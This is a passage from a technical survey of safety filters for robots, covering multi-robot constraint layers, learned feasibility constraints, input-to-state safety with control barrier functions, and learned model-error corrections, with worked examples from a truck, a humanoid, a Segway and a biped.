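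Robot i has a constraint for each of its nearest neighbours and obstacles, with its own slacks and its own residual cᵢ. The chain rule gives

cᵢ' = ψᵢ + Jᵢ(uᵢ, u_μᵢ)

where Jᵢ contains only robot i's own controls. The drift ψᵢ collects everything else, including the term (∂kᵢ/∂xⱼ)xⱼ' for each neighbour j. If robot i knows this drift, its layer can cancel it, and the proof for a single robot applies: a robot that starts with cᵢ = 0 keeps cᵢ = 0. The constraint between two robots is the same for both, so it holds as long as one of them enforces it. If every robot enforces its own list, the whole team is safe.

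The proof doesn't need to know how the neighbours choose their actions, but it does need xⱼ', the rate of change of their states. Guo and colleagues assume that each robot observes its neighbours' positions and velocities. That would be enough if the constraints depended only on position. But these robots control their acceleration, so the constraint has to include a braking distance:

kᵢⱼ = (r + d₀ + v²/(2a))² − q² ≤ 0

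Here q is the distance between the two robots, r the required separation, d₀ a fixed margin and v the speed at which they approach each other. For two robots, a is 2a_max, because both can brake at up to a_max. The rate of change of kᵢⱼ depends on the rate of change of v, and therefore on the neighbour's acceleration. The neighbour's safety layer sets that acceleration at the same moment, based on what robot i does.

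When two robots meet head-on at the limit of this constraint, their braking must add up to 2a_max. Each robot's equation sets its own braking to 2a_max minus the other's. The two equations are identical, so they do not determine how much each robot should brake. If each robot uses the other's acceleration from one step earlier, starting from zero, both alternate between braking at 2a_max and not braking. Motors limited to a_max happen to end this cycle, because both robots then settle at full braking, but the theorem does not model motor limits.

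The acceleration limits can be a problem when one robot cannot brake, for instance because a third is close behind it. Suppose two robots approach each other at 0.5 metres per second each, and a_max is 1 metre per second squared. The constraint reserves 25 centimetres for braking, which assumes that both robots brake. If only one does, it needs 1 second to match the other's velocity, and the gap shrinks by 50 centimetres. Reserving enough distance for one robot to brake alone would cover this case, but the robots would have to keep further apart.

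The braking term also makes the rank condition fail when two robots stand still at the limit. The derivative of v²/(2a) with respect to v is zero at v = 0, so acceleration has no immediate effect on the constraint. If an error leaves two robots at rest slightly too close together, the contraction term does not separate them.

### Safe rates in six simulated environments

Guo and colleagues train teams of three robots and measure the safe rate, the share of robots that violate no constraint during a whole run. In the first three environments, point-shaped robots cover a set of targets, go to assigned targets or form a line. The other environments use vehicles that steer like bicycles, simplified drones and a detailed quadrotor model.

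| Environment | Safe rate without layer or planner | Safe rate with layer only | Safe rate with layer and planner | Success rate with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
| LidarTarget | 62.4% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 71.9% |
| LidarLine | 33.3% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| LinearDrone | 74.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
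| CrazyFlie | 74.2% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The layer accounts for most of the improvement, but the planner also matters. In LidarLine, the planner reduces the share of unsafe robots from 3.1 to 0.3 percent. The theorem's guarantee holds for any proposed action, so the planner should make no difference to safety. Part of the measured safety therefore comes from the planner keeping robots out of situations the layer cannot handle, and the robots could be less safe with a different planner.

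The trained teams also worked with up to 21 robots or obstacles on a map of the same size. Their safe rates stayed close to 100 percent, while those of the competing learned methods fell sharply. This is partly because each robot is designed to consider only its three nearest neighbours and obstacles. However, these rates are per robot, and the share of runs without a violation would be lower. At a safe rate of 99.8 percent, a run with 21 robots has on average 0.04 unsafe robots, so 2 to 4 percent of runs contain a violation, depending on whether violations happen in pairs or singly.

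Guo and colleagues name four causes for the remaining violations, which affect fewer than 2 percent of robots. The layer acts at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes continuous time. The layer considers only the nearest neighbours, and when that set changes, a new constraint may already be violated. A robot can also have more active constraints than controls, and in the plane it has only two controls. Finally, each robot estimates its neighbours' states from its own sensors. Guo and colleagues do not measure how much each cause contributes. The missing accelerations could be part of the fourth cause, although better sensors would not determine which robot should brake.

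The theorem has no disturbance term, so it does not limit the size of these violations. For a single robot, the ISS argument turns sampling and estimation errors into a bound of the form gω/λ. In a team, however, each robot's correction disturbs its neighbours, and a bound would require these effects to shrink as they pass from robot to robot. If a robot's neighbours change over time, a separate argument is also needed, because each change can introduce a new residual.

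### Constraints learned from violations

Some constraints have no formula that an engineer could write down. The braking distance of a wheeled robot that has to avoid another robot's swinging arm is one example. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced D-ATACOM for such cases. The robot's motion model is still given, but the robot only observes the value of k at each step. From these values it learns a *feasibility value function*, the expected sum of all future violations under the current policy π:

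V_F(x) = E[Σ γᵗ max(0, k(xₜ))], starting from x₀ = x

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later violations less weight. A robot that is moving too fast to stop before a wall has a positive V_F while it is still in the safe set, so the function learns the braking distance from experience.

A network predicts the mean and standard deviation of this sum. The layer keeps the conditional value at risk of the sum below a threshold δ. After each episode, the algorithm compares the observed violations with a budget and lowers δ if the robot has exceeded it. A separate memory stores unsafe experiences so that the network does not forget them once they become rare.

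The constraint is less conservative than its name suggests. In two of the three test tasks, the best setting averaged over the worst 90 percent of outcomes. For a normal distribution, that average is only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. At that setting, most of the safety adjustment comes from δ.

Günster and colleagues compare D-ATACOM with other safe learning methods in simulation, using 25 random seeds. In the navigation task, D-ATACOM had the fewest violations and the best performance, and was the only method that actively dodged the other robot. With a three-joint air hockey arm, it was safer than the general-purpose methods but learned more slowly, and it played cautiously near the edge of the table. The original ATACOM layer did slightly better on this task when its constraint included the braking distance, but when the constraint left it out, the violations were similar to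 those of a policy without any safety method.

In the third task, a cart balances a pole while moving to a target. The cart needed a violation budget of 40. With a budget of 5 or less, it balanced the pole in place and did not move toward the target, because the threshold had shrunk towards zero.

Günster and colleagues also added noise and unmodelled friction to the air hockey simulation. The arm scored less, but its violations stayed about the same because V_F includes the violations that the wrong model causes. However, the robot has to violate constraints to learn from its violations, which rules out training from scratch on most real machines.

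### What remains of the proof when k is an estimate

Günster and colleagues do not prove a bound for the learned constraint, but part of the original argument still applies. The layer uses k̂ = (predicted risk) − δ. As long as the network does not change and J_u has full row rank, the residual for k̂ obeys c' = −λc, whatever the policy proposes. The set k̂ ≤ 0 is therefore forward invariant, and the ISS bound applies to k̂.

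Bounding k from a bound on k̂ is easier here than for a general estimate. All terms in V_F are non-negative and the first is the current violation, so max(0, k(x)) ≤ V_F(x) for every policy. The predicted risk is also never below the predicted mean. If the network underestimates V_F by at most ε, the current violation is therefore at most δ + ε plus the ultimate bound for k̂. With a perfect network and no disturbance, the violation is at most δ.

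In practice ε is unknown, and it is likely to be largest in states the robot has rarely visited. The network also changes at every training step, so k̂ can change even when the robot is still. If each update raises k̂ by 0.001 and the contraction term removes a fifth of the residual per step, the residual settles at 0.005. The rank condition is also uncertain. Where the network's output is flat, its gradient is zero and the contraction term cannot bring the robot back.

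Magliano and colleagues test whether the value function is needed. For a planar arm controlled by velocity, k alone is enough, because the arm can stop immediately. They train a network to predict k directly, with a fixed δ and without the usual warm-up phase of unprotected movement. This version learned faster and more safely than the others they compared. Its prediction error is also easier to check, because engineers can compare the network's output with measured values of k. For an arm controlled by acceleration, the network would also have to learn the braking distance.

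Their main change modifies the action rather than k and lets a robot back away from a limit at full speed. With known constraints, it made learning faster across 15 random seeds and several simulated tasks. Constraint violations were similar or lower, except early in training, when the robot moves more freely. With D-ATACOM, it helped the velocity-controlled arm but had no clear effect on the acceleration-controlled one.

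On the seven-joint air hockey arm, the faster shots led to small violations, which Magliano and colleagues attribute to the low-level motor controller that the model leaves out. In the theorem's terms, a better policy had increased ω. Their safety measure sums the violations over an episode, so fifty steps at 1 millimetre count as much as one step at 5 centimetres, although only the second would exceed a 1-centimetre margin.

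## Input-to-state safety with barrier functions

Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with a barrier-function filter on a simulated quadrotor. The theory of how such filters behave under disturbances is called *input-to-state safety* (ISSf). Its guarantee, like ATACOM's, holds for any policy. The theory also shows how adding one term to the filter can tighten the bound, and engineers have tried that term on a truck and a humanoid robot.

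### The barrier condition and the filter

A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so a single constraint gives h = −k. For the model x' = f(x) + G(x)u, the chain rule yields

h' = L_f h + L_g h u

Here L_f h = ∇h·f is the rate of change of h when the motor commands are zero, and the row vector L_g h = ∇hᵀG describes how strongly each command affects h. The function h is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if in every state some command satisfies

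L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h)

where α is increasing and α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all, and outside it has to rise.

The filter computes the command u closest to the policy's action u_p that satisfies the inequality above. This means minimising |u − u_p|² subject to that inequality, which is a *quadratic program* that a computer can solve at every control step. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the solution when there is one constraint. If u_p already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged, and otherwise it adds the smallest multiple of (L_g h)ᵀ that makes the inequality hold. On the rail, with h = 1 − x and α(h) = αh, the result is the familiar speed cap.

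A function can describe a safe set correctly without being a CBF. Alan and colleagues balance a pendulum with a motor at its base and want to limit its angle θ and angular speed ν. The function h = 1 − θ²/a² − ν²/b² defines an elliptical safe set, but it is not a CBF. When the pendulum is momentarily at rest just past the largest allowed angle, the motor's torque has no immediate effect on h, so it cannot make h rise as the CBF condition requires. Subtracting θν/(ab) from h tilts the ellipse and fixes the problem.

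### The bound for an unmodified filter

Suppose the motors deliver u + d when the filter commands u. If α(h) = αh and |L_g h| = 1, the barrier condition becomes

h' ≥ −αh − |d|

With |d| ≤ ω, the comparison argument used for ISS gives

h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0) − (ω/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

If the robot starts in the safe set, h therefore never falls below −ω/α, and if it starts outside, h ends up at that level or higher. For α = 2 per second and a disturbance of 1 metre per second, the largest violation is 50 centimetres.

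If |L_g h| can grow without limit, there may be no bound on the constraint violation. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives the example x' = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. Without a disturbance, u = 0 keeps the state safe. But if a disturbance d = 1 is added to u and x starts at 2, the state reaches infinity after about 0.7 time units.

### Input-to-state safety

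ISSf describes the more favourable case, in which the violation has a limit that depends on the disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames call a safe set input-to-state safe if there is a class K function γ such that the enlarged set

h(x) + γ(sup |d|) ≥ 0

is forward invariant. With no disturbance, this is the original safe set. Unlike ISS with respect to a set, the definition does not require a robot outside the enlarged set to return. The barrier inequality does ensure a return if it also holds out there.

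*Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of input-to-state safety to a 2006 work on non-overshooting control, in which a controller has to bring an output to its target without passing it. Romdlony and Jayawardhana introduced the term in 2016 for systems that must stay away from a set of unsafe states. Kolathaya and Ames restated the property in terms of an enlarged safe set and showed how to construct a suitable controller from a CBF. Lyu and colleagues have since proved a converse, that every input-to-state safe system has a barrier function that certifies it, which matches Sontag and Wang's result for ISS.

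### The added term

Kolathaya and Ames borrow their construction from Sontag's 1989 paper on ISS. Take a command that satisfies the plain barrier condition and add (1/ε)(L_g h)ᵀ, which pushes in the direction that raises h fastest. The constant ε > 0 sets the strength of the push. (Kolathaya and Ames put ε in the numerator, so in their paper a larger ε means a stronger push. The form here is the one in later work.) The rate of change of h is now

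h' ≥ −αh + |L_g h|²/ε − |L_g h||d|

The last two terms can be rewritten by completing the square:

|L_g h|²/ε − |L_g h||d| = (|L_g h|/√ε − √ε|d|/2)² − ε|d|²/4

Since the square is never negative, h' ≥ −αh − ε|d|²/4, and a robot that starts in the safe set satisfies

h ≥ −ε|d|²/(4α)

where |d| stands for the largest disturbance. L_g h has dropped out, so the bound holds even where L_g h is very large. In Kolathaya and Ames's example, the added term is −x², and it keeps x below 2.25 when |d| is at most 1. (It has a side effect. If x starts at −2, the same term drives the state to minus infinity almost at once, without ever leaving the safe set.)

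With α = 2, |d| = 1 and ε = 0.4, the bound is 0.05, or 5 centimetres if h is a distance in metres. Without the added term, it was 50 centimetres.

The comparison overstates the benefit of the added term. The new bound is tight only when the square is zero, which happens at |L_g h| = ε|d|/2, or 0.2 here. At that value the plain filter's bound is 10 centimetres instead of 50, so the added term halves the violation.

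On the rail |L_g h| is 1, and the bound is very loose. The inequality before completing the square gives h' ≥ −2h + 2.5 − 1, so h rises whenever it is below 0.75. The robot therefore never leaves the safe set, and the disturbance cannot hold it closer than 75 centimetres to the wall. In effect, the added term is a safety margin of 1/(αε), or 1.25 metres. An engineer who relied on the bound would choose a far smaller ε than necessary, because ε = 1 already prevents every violation on this rail, while the bound still allows one of 12.5 centimetres.

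If ε is too small, the controller keeps the state unnecessarily far from the safety boundary. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with |L_g h| = 1, α = 1 and the disturbance 3 sin t, in which the controller has no filter and always applies the added term. With ε = 1, h swings around 2 and dips to about −0.1. With ε = 0.1, h swings around 11 and the state stays safe, but the resting point moves from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 11.

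### Tunable input-to-state safety

A robot needs protection near the boundary and freedom away from it. In the 2021 paper Alan and colleagues therefore let ε grow with h, for instance as

ε(h) = ε₀e^(rh)

Deep inside the safe set ε is large and the added term fades. As h falls, ε shrinks and the push gets stronger, most of all after a violation has begun. They call this *tunable* ISSf. For |d| ≤ δ, the lowest guaranteed value h* solves

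h* = −ε(h*)δ²/(4α)

The theorem requires that ε never decrease as h grows, because the proof tracks the quantity h + ε(h)δ²/(4α), which defines the enlarged set. If ε is non-decreasing, this quantity rises whenever h does, so a filter that raises h at the edge of the enlarged set keeps the robot inside it.

### An automated truck

The 2022 paper reports a test on a heavy truck without a trailer, following a car that brakes hard. The barrier function is the distance to the car minus a required distance, which is about 21.5 metres when both vehicles drive at 16 metres per second and 2 metres when both stand still. α is 0.1 per second. The filter acts on a hand-designed cruise controller, so nothing in this system is learned. To make the runs comparable, Alan and colleagues fed the truck a recording of one braking manoeuvre instead of live data from the car.

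The plain filter kept h above zero in simulation, but on the road it failed consistently, because the truck's acceleration lags behind the command. The largest difference between commanded and actual acceleration was around 4 metres per second squared, and the designers set δ to 4.5. They then tried nine settings of the tunable filter, with three runs each. Six of them show the pattern:

| ε₀ | r, per metre | Guaranteed lowest h | Measured lowest h | Extra following distance |
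|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |

With a constant ε (r = 0), the guarantees are too loose to be useful, and tightening them even to −40 metres makes the truck follow at twice the intended 25 metres. Letting ε grow with h greatly improves this tradeoff. The truck drives almost exactly the same under the fourth setting as under the second, but the fourth setting's guarantee is 29 times tighter.

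However, a tighter guarantee does not reliably mean a safer setting. The last row of the table has the tightest guarantee but the worst measured violation. A larger r weakens the added term while h is still positive and strengthens it only once the distance is already too short, so the truck brakes later.

A guarantee of −4.38 metres doesn't rule out a crash either. The required distance shrinks to 2 metres at standstill, so the enlarged set includes states in which the truck has hit a stationary car at about 2 metres per second.

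The inequality before completing the square gives a tighter bound here. As long as the truck is no slower than the car, |L_g h| is at least 1.1, and for ε₀ = 0.5 and r = 0.4 the inequality implies that h stays above about −1.7 metres. The truck then stops at least 30 centimetres short of the car. This calculation assumes that the brakes deliver the braking the filter commands and that the disturbance stays below 4.5. The 4.5 limit comes from runs with the plain filter, and a filter that changes its commands more abruptly could cause a larger disturbance.

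### A humanoid robot

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) applies the constant-ε version to TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall with 33 joints. One controller proposes joint velocities, the filter corrects them, and a second controller computes torques that also keep the robot balanced. The filter's model is q' = v + d, where q is the robot's configuration (mainly its joint angles), v is the velocity the filter outputs, and d is the effect of everything the model leaves out, including the robot's mass.

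In simulation, Lee and colleagues made the robot's links 20 percent heavier than the controller assumed. The robot's hands had to trace circles that ran through its own torso. Without the filter, the left hand overlapped the torso by more than 5 centimetres, and with the ISSf filter the two never touched. In a stepping task, the feet overlapped by more than 3 centimetres without the filter and stayed apart with it.

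A plain barrier filter left about half of the collisions in the hand task, regardless of α. A likely reason is that it lets the requested motion run along the boundary, where a tracking error causes a collision in one direction but not the other. The ISSf filter with ε = 10 prevented all collisions for α up to 30 per second. At 35 and above, the velocity commands began to jitter and collisions returned. The term ε|d|²/(4α) shrinks as α rises if |d| is fixed, but jerky commands are harder to track, which can increase |d|.

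On the real robot, the control model was about 6 percent too light, at 96 kilograms instead of 102. A person steered the robot through a virtual-reality headset and pushed its hand towards a small box. With ε = 30, none of the four pushes violated the constraint. With ε = 50, all three trials violated it, by up to 8 centimetres. The software represented the hand and the box as spheres, and the box's sphere extended several centimetres beyond the box, so an overlap of 8 centimetres does not necessarily mean that the hand touched the box.

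These trials compare settings but do not check the bound, because the formula requires the largest error in joint velocity and the mismatches of 20 and 6 percent are in mass. If the 8-centimetre overlap was within the bound, the bound at ε = 30 with the same disturbance and α would be at least 4.8 centimetres, too loose to predict the clean result. Lee and colleagues instead choose α and ε by a practical rule from earlier work, starting with small values and raising them until the robot performs well enough.

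The commands in these experiments came from a model-based controller or a human operator. Lee and colleagues leave combining their method with learned locomotion policies to future work. The proof would still hold for a learned policy, but the policy could make the disturbance larger, as happened with the air hockey arm.

### Limits on the motors

The added term grows as ε shrinks and eventually exceeds what any motor can deliver. On the rail with ε = 0.4, the filter commands the robot to retreat from the wall at 2.5 metres per second. If the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, no available command satisfies the filter's condition. For the truck with ε₀ = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the guarantee in the table depends on the filter adding more than 12 metres per second squared of braking at h = −4.38 metres, which is more than gravitational acceleration and more than tyres can provide.

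Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, work out exactly how small ε may be. Let σ be the largest value of L_g h u that the motors can achieve. An admissible command exists if and only if

ε(h) ≥ |L_g h|²/(L_f h + α(h) + σ)

provided the denominator is positive. If it is negative, even the plain filter has no solution, and no choice of ε can help. At the wall on the rail, with a top speed of 1 metre per second, the condition is ε ≥ 1. Preventing all violations there requires ε ≤ 1/ω. Both are possible only if the robot can move at least as fast as the disturbance pushes it.

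When ε(h) = ε₀e^(rh), taking logarithms makes the condition linear in ln ε₀ and r. Li and colleagues sample the safe set, add an allowance for the gaps between samples, and find both parameters with a linear program before the robot starts. They test the method on a simulated car whose acceleration must stay between −6 and 0.8 metres per second squared, with a constant disturbance of 1.2. The acceleration exceeded these limits with hand-tuned parameters from the earlier approach, but stayed within them with the new parameters. The new parameters also gave a shorter following distance than the other methods compared.

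However, the printed parameters fail the paper's own test. The linear program returned ε₀ = 0.0056, but with both cars at rest on the boundary of the safe set, |L_g h| is 1.1 and σ is 6.6, so ε₀ would have to be at least 0.18. The allowance for gaps between samples is also too small, because it is based on h changing by at most 0.2 per unit of distance in the state space. Since h includes the following distance itself, it can change by at least 1.

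Another gap is that the theorem only requires a command to exist for every state in the safe set. A disturbed robot may be slightly outside that set, where ε is smaller and the filter's constraint is stricter, so the condition should hold throughout the enlarged set. Neither problem affects the formula for the smallest ε, which engineers can evaluate for their own robot.

*Backup controllers* build the motor limits into the safe set. Suppose a robot approaches a wall and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Full braking is a backup controller, and it brings the robot to a standstill that the robot can hold indefinitely. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state and permits only commands after which the robot could still stop before the wall. At 1 metre from the wall, it allows speeds of up to 2 metres per second. Because the backup controller respects the motor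 limits, the filter always has at least one admissible command.

In earlier versions of this method, the controller that reached the final safe region also had to keep the robot there. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee et al., 2026) separates the two tasks. One controller may steer aggressively towards the region, and a second, verified controller takes over as the robot arrives. This can enlarge the set of permitted states, but the model doesn't include disturbances. If a disturbance accelerates the robot towards a wall at 0.5 metres per second squared, a robot that starts braking from 2 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre hits the wall at 1 metre per second.

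Lyu and colleagues show that one family of ISSf controllers can tolerate a motor that is weaker or stronger than the model assumes, as long as it multiplies every command by an unknown constant factor of at least one half. These controllers require a larger control effort.

### Robust invariance

*Robust invariance* demands that no violation occur for any disturbance in a known set, such as |d| ≤ δ. A barrier filter can enforce it by subtracting the worst case in advance:

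L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) + |L_g h|δ

The disturbance can lower h' by at most the last term, so h' ≥ −α(h) still holds and the original safe set stays forward invariant. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (Kim and Sloth, 2025) includes this term in a filter for a polishing robot, whose contact force must stay within limits that change with the contact area.

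With this approach, the truck would follow more than 90 metres behind the car at a steady 16 metres per second, because the condition requires h to be at least 71 metres when α = 0.1 and δ = 4.5. With the tunable filter, using ε₀ = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the truck followed at about 30 metres. The robust filter is designed for a permanent error of 4.5 metres per second squared, while the real error was mostly a delay.

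A less cautious method is to look for the *maximal robust invariant set*, the largest set of states from which some controller can keep the robot safe against every allowed disturbance. For the robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared against a push of up to 0.5, this set contains the states from which braking at 1.5 is enough to stop before the wall. At 1 metre from the wall, the robot can therefore be moving at up to about 1.7 metres per second.

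Few robots have such a simple formula. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, compute the set as a game in which a policy maximizes the lowest future value of h and an adversary minimizes it. A state belongs to the set if the policy can keep that value at or above zero. They prove that their algorithm converges when there are finitely many states and actions. For continuous problems, they train neural networks for both players and report no violations on classic control tasks under the learned adversary. The proof does not cover these learned policies, and a stronger adversary might still cause a violation.

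ISSf is attractive because the designer does not need to know δ beforehand. The bound on the violation holds for disturbances of every size and grows with them, so an unexpectedly strong push still causes only a limited violation if the motors can deliver the correction. Robust invariance gives no general guarantee for disturbances larger than δ. Outside the maximal set, the worst disturbance forces a violation whatever the controller does. However, the ISSf theorem still holds when the enlarged set contains a collision, as it did for the truck. To rule out a collision, the engineer has to compute the size of the enlarged set, which also requires a value of δ.

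## Learned model error as the disturbance on a Segway and a walking robot

The bound on constraint violation under a barrier filter shrinks with the disturbance, so engineers can tighten it by training a network to predict the model's error. The filter corrects for the predicted error, and only the remaining error counts as a disturbance. Between 2019 and 2021, a group at the California Institute of Technology developed the theory of this approach and tested it on a Segway and a two-legged robot.

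### One number for the model error

The Segway's state has four components: position, speed, pitch angle and pitch rate. Its model error d therefore has four components too, and the error of a biped with five joint angles has ten. But a barrier filter uses the model only to predict h', so the only part of the error that matters is

δ = ∇h·d

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, call δ the *projected disturbance*. (In the discussion of barrier filters above, δ was a limit on d itself.) A system is *projection-to-state safe* if it meets the definition of input-to-state safety with δ in place of d, so the size of the enlarged safe set depends on the largest |δ|. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019) had made the same substitution in the definition of ISS in *A Control Lyapunov Perspective on Episodic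 Learning via Projection to State Stability*. In their *projection-to-state stability*, δ is the error in the predicted V' of a Lyapunov function, and the bound on the distance from the target depends on the size of δ.

The real h' is the modelled h' plus δ, so h' ≥ −αh − |δ|, and the bound for an unmodified barrier filter carries over. If |δ| never exceeds δ̄, a robot that starts in the safe set always satisfies

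h ≥ −δ̄/α

For example, a robot moves on a flat floor near a straight wall, where h is its distance to the wall and α = 2 per second. It slips at 0.5 metres per second along the wall and 0.1 towards it. The whole error has size 0.51, and a bound based on it allows a violation of about 25 centimetres. Only the slip towards the wall changes h, so δ̄ is 0.1 and the bound is 5 centimetres. If a network predicts this slip to within 0.05 metres per second, the bound falls to 2.5 centimetres, however poorly the network predicts the slip along the wall.

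The bound depends on the largest error, so a network that halves the error almost everywhere but leaves it at 0.1 in one spot near the wall does not improve the bound.

### Learning in episodes on a Segway

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, describe the training procedure. The robot runs with its current filter while software records the states, the commands and h. Differentiating h numerically gives the real h', and subtracting the model's prediction gives samples of δ. Networks then fit these samples with

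δ̂ = b̂(x) + â(x)·u

where b̂ captures errors that do not depend on the command, such as friction, and â those that do, such as a weak motor. The filter adds δ̂ to its prediction of h' and the robot runs again. The new filter takes the robot to states that the old data do not cover, so each episode adds its data to the earlier ones and the networks train again. At first the robot applies a weighted average of the old and new filters' commands, with more weight on the new one as training continues.

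In simulation, the Segway had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within an ellipse. Its mass and electrical parameters differed from the model's values by up to 15 percent. With the uncorrected filter, h fell below zero twice during the test run, but after ten episodes it stayed above zero.

On the real Segway, the constraint limited only the pitch rate, so it did not prevent the Segway from slowly tipping too far. Taylor and colleagues recorded three runs with the uncorrected filter, trained the networks once on all three instead of using the repeated loop, and gave the learned filter full weight. Without the correction, h fell below zero, but with it h stayed positive.

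The 2020 experiments added the bound. The simulated Segway had to stay within 1 metre of its starting point, despite sensor noise and delayed commands. The real one had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within an ellipse while following a motion that would otherwise have tipped it over. After training, Taylor and colleagues ran the Segway once with the learned filter and computed δ̄ along that run, with and without the learned correction. In both simulation and hardware, the correction reduced δ̄ and so raised the guaranteed minimum of h, −δ̄/α, and the measured h stayed above this minimum. (The paper's condition for the minimum omits the minus sign.) The paper plots these results but does not give values for δ̄ or the lowest h, or the number of episodes.

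Both values of δ̄ come from the same run, so they are not a comparison of the Segway before and after learning. With the uncorrected filter, the Segway would have followed a different path, and δ̄ would have been different.

### A biped on stepping stones

*Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to AMBER-3M, a 22-kilogram walking robot with point feet. The robot has one fewer motor than joint angles, so it cannot place a foot and pause to correct its balance. Two barrier functions keep the swinging foot in a strip centred on the next stepping stone. The strip starts wide and narrows to the width of the stone as the foot lands.

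Estimating â and b̂ separately requires varied commands in similar states, which could make a biped fall. The network therefore learns δ as a function of the state alone, for the commands that the previous filter gave in each state. But the corrected filter gives different commands, so δ changes again.

On the rail, whether such corrections converge depends on the size of the model error. Suppose the motor is stronger than modelled by a fraction s, so that x' = (1 + s)u, and the policy keeps driving towards the wall. With α = 2, each new filter commands 2h − s·u_old, where u_old is the previous filter's command in the same state. For s = 0.2, the commands are 2h, 1.6h and 1.68h, approaching the correct value of about 1.67h. If the motor is more than twice as strong as modelled, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave the convergence of their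 algorithm to future work.

The largest violations fell considerably:

| Test | Model error | Episodes | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 4 cm stones | Limbs with ten times the modelled inertia | 3 | 2.0 cm | 0.3 cm |
| Real robot, 8 cm stones | Joint friction, inexact masses and inertias | 2 | 9.2 cm | 1.9 cm |

Before learning, the simulated robot missed a stone and fell over. A filter that subtracted a constant worst-case δ̄ also kept the simulated foot in the strip, but the robot stamped its feet and bent its torso too far.

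On the real robot, the controller assumed the stones were 8 centimetres wide, but they were actually 10 centimetres wide. If the centres matched, this left a margin of 1 centimetre on each side, so a foot that landed with a violation of 1.9 centimetres would have missed the stone. The robot crossed safely, so the largest violation probably occurred earlier in a step, when it does no harm.

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues trained the network to minimise the mean absolute error because outliers have little influence on it. Some outliers are only noise from differentiating h, but a real one determines δ̄, and this training objective does little to reduce such an error.

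### A check after the run

In the 2020 Segway tests, δ̄ came from the same run to which the bound was applied. Since δ is defined as the measured h' minus the predicted h', the inequality h ≥ −δ̄/α holds for any run in which the filter met its condition. It would hold even if the Segway fell over, because the fall would produce a large δ̄. The plots confirm that the filter and the calculation worked, but they could not have refuted the guarantee.

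The theorem makes a prediction because it assumes |δ| ≤ δ̄ in every state, but a single run only shows that the true maximum of |δ| is at least as large as the value observed. For the biped, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues report no δ̄. They infer the improvement in δ from the 7.3-centimetre drop in the violation, whereas the theorem bounds the violation using δ̄. Taylor and colleagues leave estimating the worst δ from data to future work.

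### Limiting the error in advance

A prediction requires a bound on the network's error in all states the robot can reach, including those without data. One way to get this bound is to assume a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the error changes between states. Taylor and colleagues derived such a bound in their work on stability. At any state, the error is at most the error measured at a data point plus L times the distance to that point.

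Suppose data cover the rail densely up to the wall, the measured errors are at most 0.02 metres per second, and L is 1 metre per second per metre. At a distance v past the wall, the error is at most 0.02 + v. With α = 2, the filter backs the robot away at a modelled speed of 2v, which exceeds the error once v is more than 2 centimetres. The robot can therefore never get more than 2 centimetres past the wall, and the proof needs no data beyond the wall. If L were 2 or more, the possible error would grow at least as fast as the correction, and this argument would give no bound.

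Engineers can limit the Lipschitz constant of the network during training, but they have to assume one for the real robot, because a sudden change in friction could lie between two data points. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten values along each dimension make 10,000 states for the Segway and 10 billion for the biped. Taylor and colleagues tested their bound only on a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were off by up to 30 percent. The learned controller kept the pendulum close to the training data, where the bound was small, while the uncorrected controller let it leave that region.

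*Gaussian processes* are statistical models that predict the error and a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the data. The real error stays within a fixed multiple of that standard deviation in all states at once, with a probability that engineers choose. This requires that measurement noise is rarely extreme and that a known constant limits how rough the error function can be, so engineers again need to know something about its smoothness beforehand. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt that combined Gaussian processes with barrier functions to explore a certified safe region with quadrotors.

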